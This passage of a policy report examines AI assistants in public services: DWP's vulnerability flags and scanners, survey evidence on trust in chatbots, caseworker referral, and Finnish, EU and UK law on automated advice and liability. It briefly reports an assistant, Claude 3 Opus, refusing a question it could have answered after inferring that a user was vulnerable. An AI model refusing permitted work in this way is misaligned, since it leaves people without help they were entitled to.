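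It was unclear what staff were supposed to record. Abrahams (2025) wrote to ask whether DWP had a "description" or a "definition" of vulnerability, because its evidence had used both words. A strict definition can exclude people in borderline cases, while a loose description can leave staff unsure when it applies.

Flags also pick out people who don't need help. Couling gave the example of the ex-offender category, which covers both someone who left prison five years ago and needs no support and someone still under release conditions. He told the committee that "markers and labels are really not the way to go here" and that the quality of the information mattered more. One improvement would be to record the help a person needs instead of the reason they need it. A note such as "Phone, don't write" would let a caseworker know what to do without revealing an addiction or a prison sentence.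 Staff who decide on sanctions would still need to know the reason, but most other staff would not.

An assistant can use a flag only if it knows who is asking. GOV.UK Chat stores conversations separately from login identities, so it would need a new link to people's benefit records. That link could get some people to the right caseworker faster, but it might deter those who already worry about what the government knows about them.

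Nobody seems to know how many vulnerable people the flags miss. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), an MP asks how the government has assessed DWP's safeguards during compliance reviews. According to the December 2026 answer, officers check for vulnerabilities before contacting a claimant and can escalate cases to specialist staff, but the answer gives no error rate. NEN's *Disability benefits claimants at increased risk of hardship as DWP underpayments rise* reports evidence to another committee that DWP's communications did not meet the needs of 43% of claimants with complex disabilities. DWP either did not know about many of these needs or did not act on them.

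### What software can infer from a message

Universal Credit claimants can write to staff through an online journal. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes software that scans about 2 million of these messages a month for signs that someone is at risk of harm. The software looks for particular words and phrases, gives each a weight, and flags the message in red if the score passes a threshold. Staff used to add these flags by hand, which took more than 24 hours.

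In 2024 the software caught 79.7% of urgent messages, and 15.3% of its flags were correct. For every 100 urgent messages, it therefore missed about 20 and raised about 440 false alarms. Most false alarms do little harm here, because a flag only moves a message up a list that staff will read anyway. If the same software triggered warm handovers, caseworkers would take about 440 needless calls for every 80 necessary ones.

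The software may miss more urgent messages than the figures suggest. It learned from flags added by specialist staff, who had reviewed only messages containing certain keywords, so an urgent message without those words counted as non-urgent in the training data. If DWP used similar labels to measure performance in 2024, it would not have counted failures to flag such messages.

DWP also acknowledges that unusual spelling can cause errors. The developers removed very rare words, which would include many misspellings, from the training data, so the software may be worse at recognising distress in messages from people with limited English or dyslexia. DWP staff still reply to every message eventually, but usually nobody reads the messages that a public assistant's software misses, so a missed message would do more damage there.

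A second tool scans about 25,000 letters a day. According to DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, the software converts each letter to text, removes personal details and uses a language model to check whether the letter fits any of eight themes, such as financial hardship, domestic abuse or suicide. Staff review the resulting list each day and can open the original letters before deciding whether to step in.

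The developers tested the scanner on at least 15 invented letters per theme, some public examples and two real letters with personal details removed. It made no errors, but by the formula for error-free tests, a scanner that passes on 15 letters could still miss up to 18% of letters on a theme, even if real letters were as clear as the invented ones. The daily review reveals false alarms but not misses, because staff see only the flagged letters. DWP has published no error rates. It could estimate the misses by having staff read a random sample of the unflagged letters.

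The Independent says that DWP reportedly does not tell claimants about the scanner, which has worried welfare experts. Someone who writes about suicide may well want a quick response, but someone who mentions an abusive partner only to explain a change of address may not want that detail shared. Removing names does not fully protect claimants' privacy, because staff can use the document's reference number to identify the person.

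It is less clear whether DWP identifies vulnerable people who phone. A parliamentary committee found in January 2025 that the department had no system for doing so, according to Benefits and Work's *PIP and DLA claimants underpaid by over £1.6 billion*. Less than two weeks later, an official told the Work and Pensions Committee that software was screening 40% of calls for particular words. Both statements could be true if the screening only helps staff follow up distressing calls and doesn't warn the person who answers them.

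More capable models also have trouble when people's lives are complicated. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, used Llama 3.1 to classify about 6,000 notes on 100 cases at a Canadian child welfare agency by whether each was relevant to the goals in the family's plan. This task differs from spotting vulnerability, but both require inferring someone's circumstances from text.

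| Length of case | Irrelevant notes marked relevant | Relevant notes missed |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 27% | 14% |
| Medium | 32% | 14% |
| Long | 47% | 15% |
| Extremely long | 38% | 13% |

The model treated almost any mention of "support" or "safety" as relevant, and missed notes that referred to a hospital by its initials. Some notes were ambiguous even to the researchers. In one case, a caseworker had reluctantly mediated between separated parents whose plan said they should see a professional mediator, and the researchers had to ask colleagues at the agency whether this counted as progress. A better model would recognise more abbreviations, but it could not settle a question on which experienced staff disagree.

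Even a correct inference can do harm if it makes the assistant refuse a question it could answer, as happened with Claude 3 Opus.

### How far people trust chatbots

A vulnerable person whom nobody recognises as vulnerable can still ask for help, but may see no reason to if they trust the assistant's answer. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025. Each person rated how much they trusted AI chatbots and five other sources to give accurate information on two of six topics, so only about a third were asked about public services. Of these, 70.8% trusted chatbots at least somewhat, including 23.5% who trusted them very much. Among those asked about legal matters, 69% trusted chatbots at least somewhat.

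People who used chatbots at least weekly had 3.4 times the odds of trusting them on public services, compared with people who used them less often or never. If half of the second group trusted chatbots, about 77% of the first group would. Men's odds were 1.5 times those of other respondents. Age and education made no significant difference to trust on public services, although older people trusted chatbots somewhat more on legal and health questions.

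We can probably learn little from the survey about the people who find digital services hardest to use. The respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 89% rated their digital skills as good or very good. Nearly 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in another 2026 survey that Enock and Margetts cite. Respondents also answered questions about chatbots in general, with examples such as ChatGPT, rather than about government assistants, which people may trust more.

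This level of trust is not necessarily too high, since it is reasonable to somewhat trust an assistant that is right 90% of the time. The difficulty is knowing which answers are wrong. A general disclaimer like the one BIT tested doesn't help with that, and regular users have probably seen many such notices. This is another reason for an assistant to state its doubts about the particular answer instead.

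On most topics, people trusted experts more than chatbots, which is encouraging for referral. But the experts in the survey were specialists in each subject, whereas a benefits claimant may reach a department they distrust. Enock and Margetts also suggest that people may choose a source they trust enough if a more trusted one is harder to reach. So someone who prefers a caseworker could still act on the chatbot's answer because the helpline is busy.

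### Why some people prefer a machine

One service user in the New Jersey workshops welcomed the idea of a chatbot because nobody answered the Social Security phone line, and saw it as a neutral backup that "doesn't have feelings". In the British survey, 31% of regular chatbot users at least occasionally used chatbots for personal support, such as talking through a problem or an important decision.

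But the service user who wanted to avoid the phone line also worried that relying too much on technology would displace one-to-one counselling. A person can prefer a chatbot to an unanswered phone and still prefer a good counsellor to both. An agency that asked only "Would you use a chatbot?" would count this person as a supporter and might then cut the service they valued most.

People may find a machine less judgmental than a human but feel no safer using it. The workshop participants feared that an AI system might store their history, expose it to hackers or lead to a police visit. An assistant should therefore not encourage people to confide in it by implying that a conversation is private when staff can read it.

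These workshops can't show how many people prefer a machine. Peng and colleagues recruited the service users through peer specialists, so all of them already had some human support, and half had never used generative AI outside it. They also reacted to an imagined system that a specialist would operate beside them. With only three days to reply to a letter, people may not do what they said they would. A service could learn more by offering both an assistant and a caseworker who answers promptly, then recording which one people choose. It would still have to check the answers, because people may choose the quicker source even when it is less accurate.

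### Offering a human to everyone or only to some

Since every way of recognising vulnerability misses people, a service could offer human help to everyone. Nobody would have to reveal an illness or accept a label, and spelling would not affect who got the offer. But confident users could fill the queue. Disability News Service's *Union report exposes how staffing crisis at DWP is harming ‘vulnerable’ claimants* (2026) describes understaffing that exposes claimants to inappropriate sanctions and poor support, so staff may have no spare capacity.

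The better choice depends on how many people caseworkers can see. Suppose 1,000 people use an assistant in a week and 100 of them are vulnerable. Software flags 50 of the vulnerable users and wrongly flags 45 others. 30% of vulnerable users and 10% of the rest accept a caseworker if offered one. The table shows how many vulnerable people get help.

| Who gets the offer | 40 places a week | 60 places | 120 places |
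|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, first come, first served | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Flagged users only | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Everyone, with flagged users first | 18 | 21 | 30 |

Offering help only to flagged users works better than an open queue when places are very scarce, but adding staff makes no difference under that restriction, because the other 50 vulnerable users never get an offer. Offering help to everyone and using the flags only to set priority does at least as well in every column. The software's mistakes also do less harm, because a person it misses waits longer but can still ask for help.

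These figures are based on the assumption that vulnerable people accept the offer more readily than others. If fear or shame reduced their acceptance rate to 10%, only 10 of them would get help even with 120 places. The wording of the offer may matter as much as who receives it. An offer such as "Would you like someone to ring you? You don't have to say why" requires no disclosure, much like HMRC's extra support pages. People could then choose practical help, such as an interpreter or a face-to-face appointment, and give the date on any letter so that staff can put urgent cases first.

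People also need to be able to reach the service they are referred to. A peer specialist in New Jersey asked a language model for a housing authority's contact details and received two wrong web addresses, an apparently non-existent street address and a phone number that did not work. An assistant should take contact details from a list that staff keep up to date. Another specialist pointed out that some clients have no phone, so the list should include places they can visit.

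A general offer is not enough for someone who may be in immediate danger. In a crisis, the peer specialists first ask whether the person is safe. An assistant should ask this too and put the person in touch with a crisis service straight away, even though many alarms will be false. If the service might send the police, the assistant should say so before the person answers.

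## Legal rules on automated advice and access to a person

An agency that voluntarily offers everyone a caseworker can withdraw the offer when its budget shrinks. Since May 2023, Finnish law has allowed an authority to give automated advice only if it also offers contact with a human.

### Finland's six conditions

The conditions are in section 6 a of the Finnish law on digital public services, which parliament added through Act 489/2023. The official text, Suomen säädöskokoelma's *Laki digitaalisten palvelujen tarjoamisesta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023), allows an authority to advise people through automated messages if:

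1. the advice does not produce an official decision;
2. the authority has checked in advance that the content is appropriate;
3. the authority has checked in advance that the service uses good, clear language;
4. users learn that they are exchanging messages with an automated service;
5. users can contact a human at the authority to continue with their matter;
6. users can save the conversation.

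The authority must also monitor the quality of the advice and name a person who is responsible for doing so.

The second condition excludes assistants such as GOV.UK Chat, because a language model writes its reply after the user asks, so staff cannot check it in advance. An authority may still use AI to work out what a question is about, as long as the software then shows an answer that staff have already approved.

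Lawmakers intended this effect. Finland's constitution makes officials personally answerable for the lawfulness of their official actions, and in 2023 nobody could settle which official would be responsible for a machine-generated reply. Lawmakers also wanted to wait for the EU's AI Act.

An advantage of prepared answers is that they explain the rule without judging an individual case. An official writing one about the Winter Fuel Payment would have had to state the limit and explain which income counts, which is a good partial answer. The official could not have told a particular pensioner that £33,000 was below the limit. But many questions have no prepared answer, and software can match a question to the wrong one. The Finnish Immigration Service closed its chatbot Kamu in October 2024, after six years, because the chatbot could no longer meet customers' needs.

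### What the Finnish bill would change

The government proposed to replace the advance check in bill 106/2026, Suomen hallitus' *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi digitaalisten palvelujen tarjoamisesta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2026).

| Subject | Rule since 2023 | Bill 106/2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Content and language | Authority checks both in advance | Authority makes sure before launch that the service meets legal requirements, then monitors whether its advice is lawful |
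| Effects on rights | No separate duty | Authority assesses the effects on legal protection and discrimination, and acts on them |
| Official decisions | Not allowed as part of advice | Other laws govern automated decisions |
| Access to a human | Contact with a human to continue the matter | Advice from a human through the authority's usual channels |
| Notice and saved conversations | Required | Required |

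The bill's planned start date is 1 January 2027 or as soon as possible afterwards. It needs parliament's approval, and the 2023 conditions apply until it takes effect. Chatbots already in use would stay under the 2023 conditions until an authority made more than minor changes to them.

The government received 75 responses to a draft in spring 2026. In *Luonnos hallituksen esitykseksi digipalvelulain 6 a §:n muuttamisesta (tekoäly neuvonnassa)* (2026), the Ministry of Justice (Oikeusministeriö) called the change fundamental and said Finland would be giving up human control over official advice and accepting that some of it may be wrong. Human advisers are often wrong too, as the Canadian audit found. But the Finnish government (Suomen hallitus) concedes that a human's mistake seldom reaches many people, whereas an assistant can repeat the same mistake to everyone who asks.

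In the University of Helsinki Legal Tech Lab's *Lausunto luonnoksesta hallituksen esitykseksi digipalvelulain 6a §:n muuttamisesta* (2026), two legal scholars objected that the draft amendment to Finland's digital services act contained no concrete guarantee of quality. They also warned that people might not notice when advice turns into a decision. Someone could ask a general question, log in, get advice based on their own records and receive a decision, all in one conversation. The point at which advice becomes a decision matters because the main legal protections in Finland, such as the right to appeal, apply to decisions.

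The Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman, who oversees the legality of official action, agreed that Finland needed rules on automated advice but found the authorities' duties in the draft unclear. In her response, Eduskunnan oikeusasiamiehen kanslia's *Luonnos hallituksen esitykseksi digipalvelulain 6 a §:n muuttamisesta (tekoäly neuvonnassa)* (2026), she pointed out that accuracy would depend more on users phrasing their questions in the right terms, a problem New York's chatbot had. She also warned that advice must not in practice shift to automated systems, because people who don't use them have an equal right to help.

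The government rewrote the duties in more detail and added examples of possible harm. It also dropped a plan, opposed by the Ombudsman for Older People and others, to let authorities leave out the notice about automation when the automation was obvious. The government still describes the new duties as somewhat more general than the current ones. The city of Helsinki and the Tax Administration had preferred general duties, which are easier to apply to different services and new technology. But under general duties, two authorities could accept very different error rates and both believe they were complying.

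### When advice counts as an automated decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may prohibit some automated advice. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing of their data if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions exist for explicit consent, for contracts, and for decisions that national law allows with suitable safeguards. Public authorities usually need the national law exception.

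The EU's Court of Justice interprets "decision" broadly, so even an assistant that only explains rules might count as making one. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a credit agency calculated a score and a bank then decided whether to lend. The court ruled that the score was itself an automated decision, because the bank almost always refused a loan when the score was poor.

Finland's Deputy Data Protection Ombudsman has applied similar reasoning to referral. Two proposed health services would have used software to help staff pick out patients who might need care. The official thought the patients the software did not pass on for a closer look would probably have been subject to automated decisions. On this reasoning, not referring someone to a human can itself be an automated decision.

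Suomen hallitus gives three examples of how advice could have a similar effect:

- An assistant acts as a gatekeeper, so that its assessment determines whether someone reaches a service or even tries to.
- A person who is entitled to a benefit does not apply because of what the assistant told them.
- The authority stores a mistaken assessment from the conversation, and it later influences a caseworker.

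The wrong answer about Guardian's Allowance would resemble the second example if the user had described their own circumstances. Someone who reads a general page and wrongly concludes that they don't qualify has not been subject to a decision about their data. The case for applying Article 22 is much stronger if an assistant uses the person's income, age and family details to tell them they don't qualify. An assistant is more likely to need a separate legal basis the more it tailors its advice.

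The Finnish bill doesn't provide one. The government considered it but did not have time to work out suitable safeguards. Each authority would therefore have to judge before launch whether its advice could amount to a decision, and redesign the service if so. The cautious design is to give a partial answer and tell the person they can still apply.

Austria's National Council passed a law in September 2026 that provides a legal basis for chatbots that help with applications and for fully automated decisions, according to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026). The law also covers "no-stop" procedures, in which people receive a benefit without applying, as families already can with family allowance. Where this works, a wrong answer cannot deter people from applying, because they don't need to apply. Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the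 EU but loosened its version of Article 22 in 2025, so most significant automated decisions are now lawful there if the person can contest them and get a human to intervene.

### Whether the AI Act treats advice as high-risk

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. All assistants that talk to people must make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. The act's transparency rules took effect in August 2026, according to *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Vaithyanathan, 2026).

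High-risk systems have heavier duties, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. An annex to the act lists the uses that can make a system high-risk. The most relevant here are access to essential public benefits and services, and migration and asylum. The entry on benefits covers systems that authorities use to assess eligibility or to grant, reduce or withdraw a benefit. An assistant that only gives the opening hours of a benefits office clearly falls outside this entry, but one that tells claimants whether they qualify comes close to assessing eligibility, even if a caseworker later decides the claim.

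A use on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The Finnish government thinks advice might sometimes qualify for this exception. But a system on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means using their data to evaluate things such as their health or finances. The University of Helsinki Legal Tech Lab doubts that an authority can tailor advice to a person without profiling them, and is certain that some advice services are high-risk.

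The categories do not closely match how much harm the user could suffer. Taxation is not on the list, so an assistant that wrongly tells someone they owe no tax on a house they gave to their sister would probably have only the transparency duty. An assistant that explains a small benefit could face the full set of duties.

The high-risk duties for these uses were due to apply from August 2026. The digital omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, postpones them to December 2027. The Helsinki scholars expected that date when they objected in April that Finland would let authorities adopt AI advice almost a year before the duties applied. A system already in use by December 2027 can be exempt from many of the duties unless its operator changes it significantly. The original act set an August 2030 deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply.

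The human oversight that the act requires is also different from human help, because an overseer monitors the system and can stop it but doesn't necessarily assist claimants. An authority could meet the requirement with one well-trained member of staff and still leave claimants waiting a long time to speak to someone.

### Who bears the loss from wrong official advice

In the United States, a person who relies on wrong official advice usually bears the loss. Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder on a disability pension, asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing it. Staff told him a rule that Congress had already changed and gave him an out-of-date form. He took on extra work, earned more than the real limit and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *OPM v. Richmond* (1990) because the Constitution allows payments from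 the Treasury only as Congress has authorised, even when an official has given wrong advice.

The rule that wrong advice cannot create an entitlement prevents junior staff, or a chatbot, from in effect rewriting the law. But it harms people who sensibly asked for advice and were given the wrong answer.

The rule looks harsher in light of Blank and Osofsky's argument about simplified guidance, because an agency can apply an exception to someone who relied on a page that left it out. People who can afford a tax adviser are more likely to learn about the exception in time. In 2022 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements to government procedure, suggested that agencies consider whether relying on an automated tool in good faith should protect a person from penalties, and tell users what they decide. This remedy is modest, because the person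 would avoid a fine but still owe the tax.

A private company can have less protection. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. A page linked from the chatbot's answer showed that the airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

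Moffatt and Richmond both relied on information from an organisation that should have known its own rules. An airline sets its own fares and can afford to honour a mistake, but an agency has no power to pay what the law does not allow, so Richmond could not have his pension payments. This limit is not a reason for a government never to compensate people for harm caused by its advice, because a legislature could authorise such compensation.

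British courts sometimes hold an authority to what it has told someone, under a doctrine called legitimate expectation. The statement must be clear, unambiguous and free of relevant qualifications. In tax cases, the person must also have disclosed all the relevant facts, as the High Court held in *ex parte MFK Underwriting* (1990). The pensioner with £33,000 would probably fail both tests, because GOV.UK Chat warns users to check its answers and the pensioner did not mention any other income. An assistant that asked for the missing facts would give its users a better answer and a stronger legal position.

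The doctrine can protect benefit claimants. In *R (K) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2023), the High Court ruled that DWP had acted unlawfully in refusing to write off more than £8,600 of Universal Credit that it had overpaid by mistake. Staff had assured the claimant that she was entitled to the money. But she had to go to court to get this ruling, and she had asked staff about her own case, not a chatbot with a disclaimer that it does not give advice.

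Compensation schemes are easier to use than courts. DWP can make special payments to people who lose money because of its maladministration, and Australia has a similar scheme for defective administration. Both are discretionary, so claimants have no right to be paid. Claimants also need some evidence of what the agency told them, so Finland's rule that users must be able to save the conversation is useful.

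The Finnish government accepts that people may expect correct advice from an authority regardless of the technology, but says this expectation protects them only if the advice was lawful and they acted in good faith. If an assistant misstates an income limit to someone, that person may therefore get no protection, because the authority cannot lawfully pay them.

Damages are also hard to get. The public body must have been at fault and must have fallen short of the standard that could reasonably be expected of it. Most losses from wrong benefits advice are purely financial, and a person can recover such losses only for especially weighty reasons unless they arose from an exercise of public power. Finnish courts have not usually treated advice as an exercise of public power. In 2023, a working group proposed requiring public bodies to compensate people for financial loss caused by wrong information.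 The government left this out of the bill because it wanted any such change to cover all official information, not only automated advice.

The Deputy Ombudsman asked what remedy someone would have if a reply was wrong but nobody had been careless, and thought they would mostly have to rely on official complaints. Language models widen this gap in remedies because an authority can test an assistant thoroughly and still know that some of its answers will be wrong. A scheme that paid for proven losses without requiring fault would close the gap and give the authority a financial reason to have the assistant abstain when an error would be expensive.

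### Who may give immigration advice and decide on food benefits

Immigration law restricts who can take over when an assistant refers someone. In Britain, unqualified people commit an offence if they give immigration advice in the course of a business, even if that business is a charity that charges nothing. The Immigration and Asylum Act 1999 defines immigration advice as advice that a person knowingly gives about a particular individual, as opposed to general guidance.

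Parliament wrote the definition for humans, and it is unclear how it applies to software, which is not a person. The organisation that runs an assistant does count as a person, but it may not know what the assistant tells each user. A charity should not rely on that lack of knowledge, since it would have deliberately set up a service that responds to people's individual circumstances. Government departments are exempt, so the regulator could not stop GOV.UK Chat from giving advice that a community group would have to register to give.

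Canada's rule is narrower. Only lawyers and certain other legal professionals, Quebec notaries and licensed immigration consultants may charge a fee to advise or represent someone in an immigration application, but a volunteer may do either for free. A British charity's assistant therefore needs a list of registered advisers for immigration referrals. A Canadian charity's assistant can also refer people to unpaid community workers, although the law does not guarantee that those workers are competent.

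For SNAP, the US food programme, federal rules generally require state employees hired under merit-based civil service standards to interview applicants and decide whether they qualify. Contractors and volunteers can explain the programme and help with forms. An assistant can do the same, but it can't replace the interview or the decision.

This rule protects applicants from a company that earns more by processing cases faster. It also lets an assistant shorten the queue only by reducing the work that reaches those employees. The rule does not specify how many employees a state must have, so Missouri could reserve its interviews for qualified staff and still leave most callers unable to reach them.

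### A right to a human and a duty to staff the line

Finland's bill has the same weakness. An authority would have to offer advice from a human, but it would not have to do so immediately or in the chat. Users of the assistant would go through the same channels as everyone else. Even under the 2023 conditions, an authority does not have to provide a live conversation, so a phone number can be enough. Under another Finnish law, when a matter is outside an authority's powers, the authority must try to direct the person to the right office, and a cold referral can satisfy this duty too.

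The bill's purpose puts the right at greater risk. A working group that did preparatory work for the bill reported in January 2025 that new technology could help maintain service levels despite staff cuts. The benefits agency Kela answered about 2.2 million calls in 2024 and the Tax Administration about 1.7 million, so the possible savings are large. The government expects assistants to take over mainly simple questions, which staff answer fastest.

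That can lead agencies to cut too many staff. Suppose calls take eight minutes on average, and an assistant takes over the easiest 30%, which take four minutes each. Advisers then get 30% fewer calls, but their total work falls by only 15%. If the agency cuts its staff by 30%, each remaining adviser has 21% more work than before, all of it on harder questions. People would still have the right to speak to a human, but they would wait longer to do so.

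A 2022 bill in Estonia would have created a stronger right by letting people choose an official over a chatbot and requiring authorities to tell them about this choice. It lapsed at the end of the parliamentary term, and a new draft from December 2025 does not mention chatbots. Most of the EU has no such rule. When the Finnish government asked other member states, 12 replied that they had no national law specifically on automation or AI in dealings between authorities and individuals. Only Hungary said it had one, which mostly covers how the state organises its central chatbot.

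Even Estonia's version would not have limited how long a person could wait for the official. A duty to staff the phone line needs a target that outsiders can check, such as the share of people who must reach a qualified adviser within a day, and a consequence for missing it. A legislature could make meeting the target a condition of running the assistant, as Finland did with the advance check. An authority that missed the target would then have to hire more advisers or switch the assistant off. Switching it off would send its users to the same phone line, so the law would need to require hiring first.
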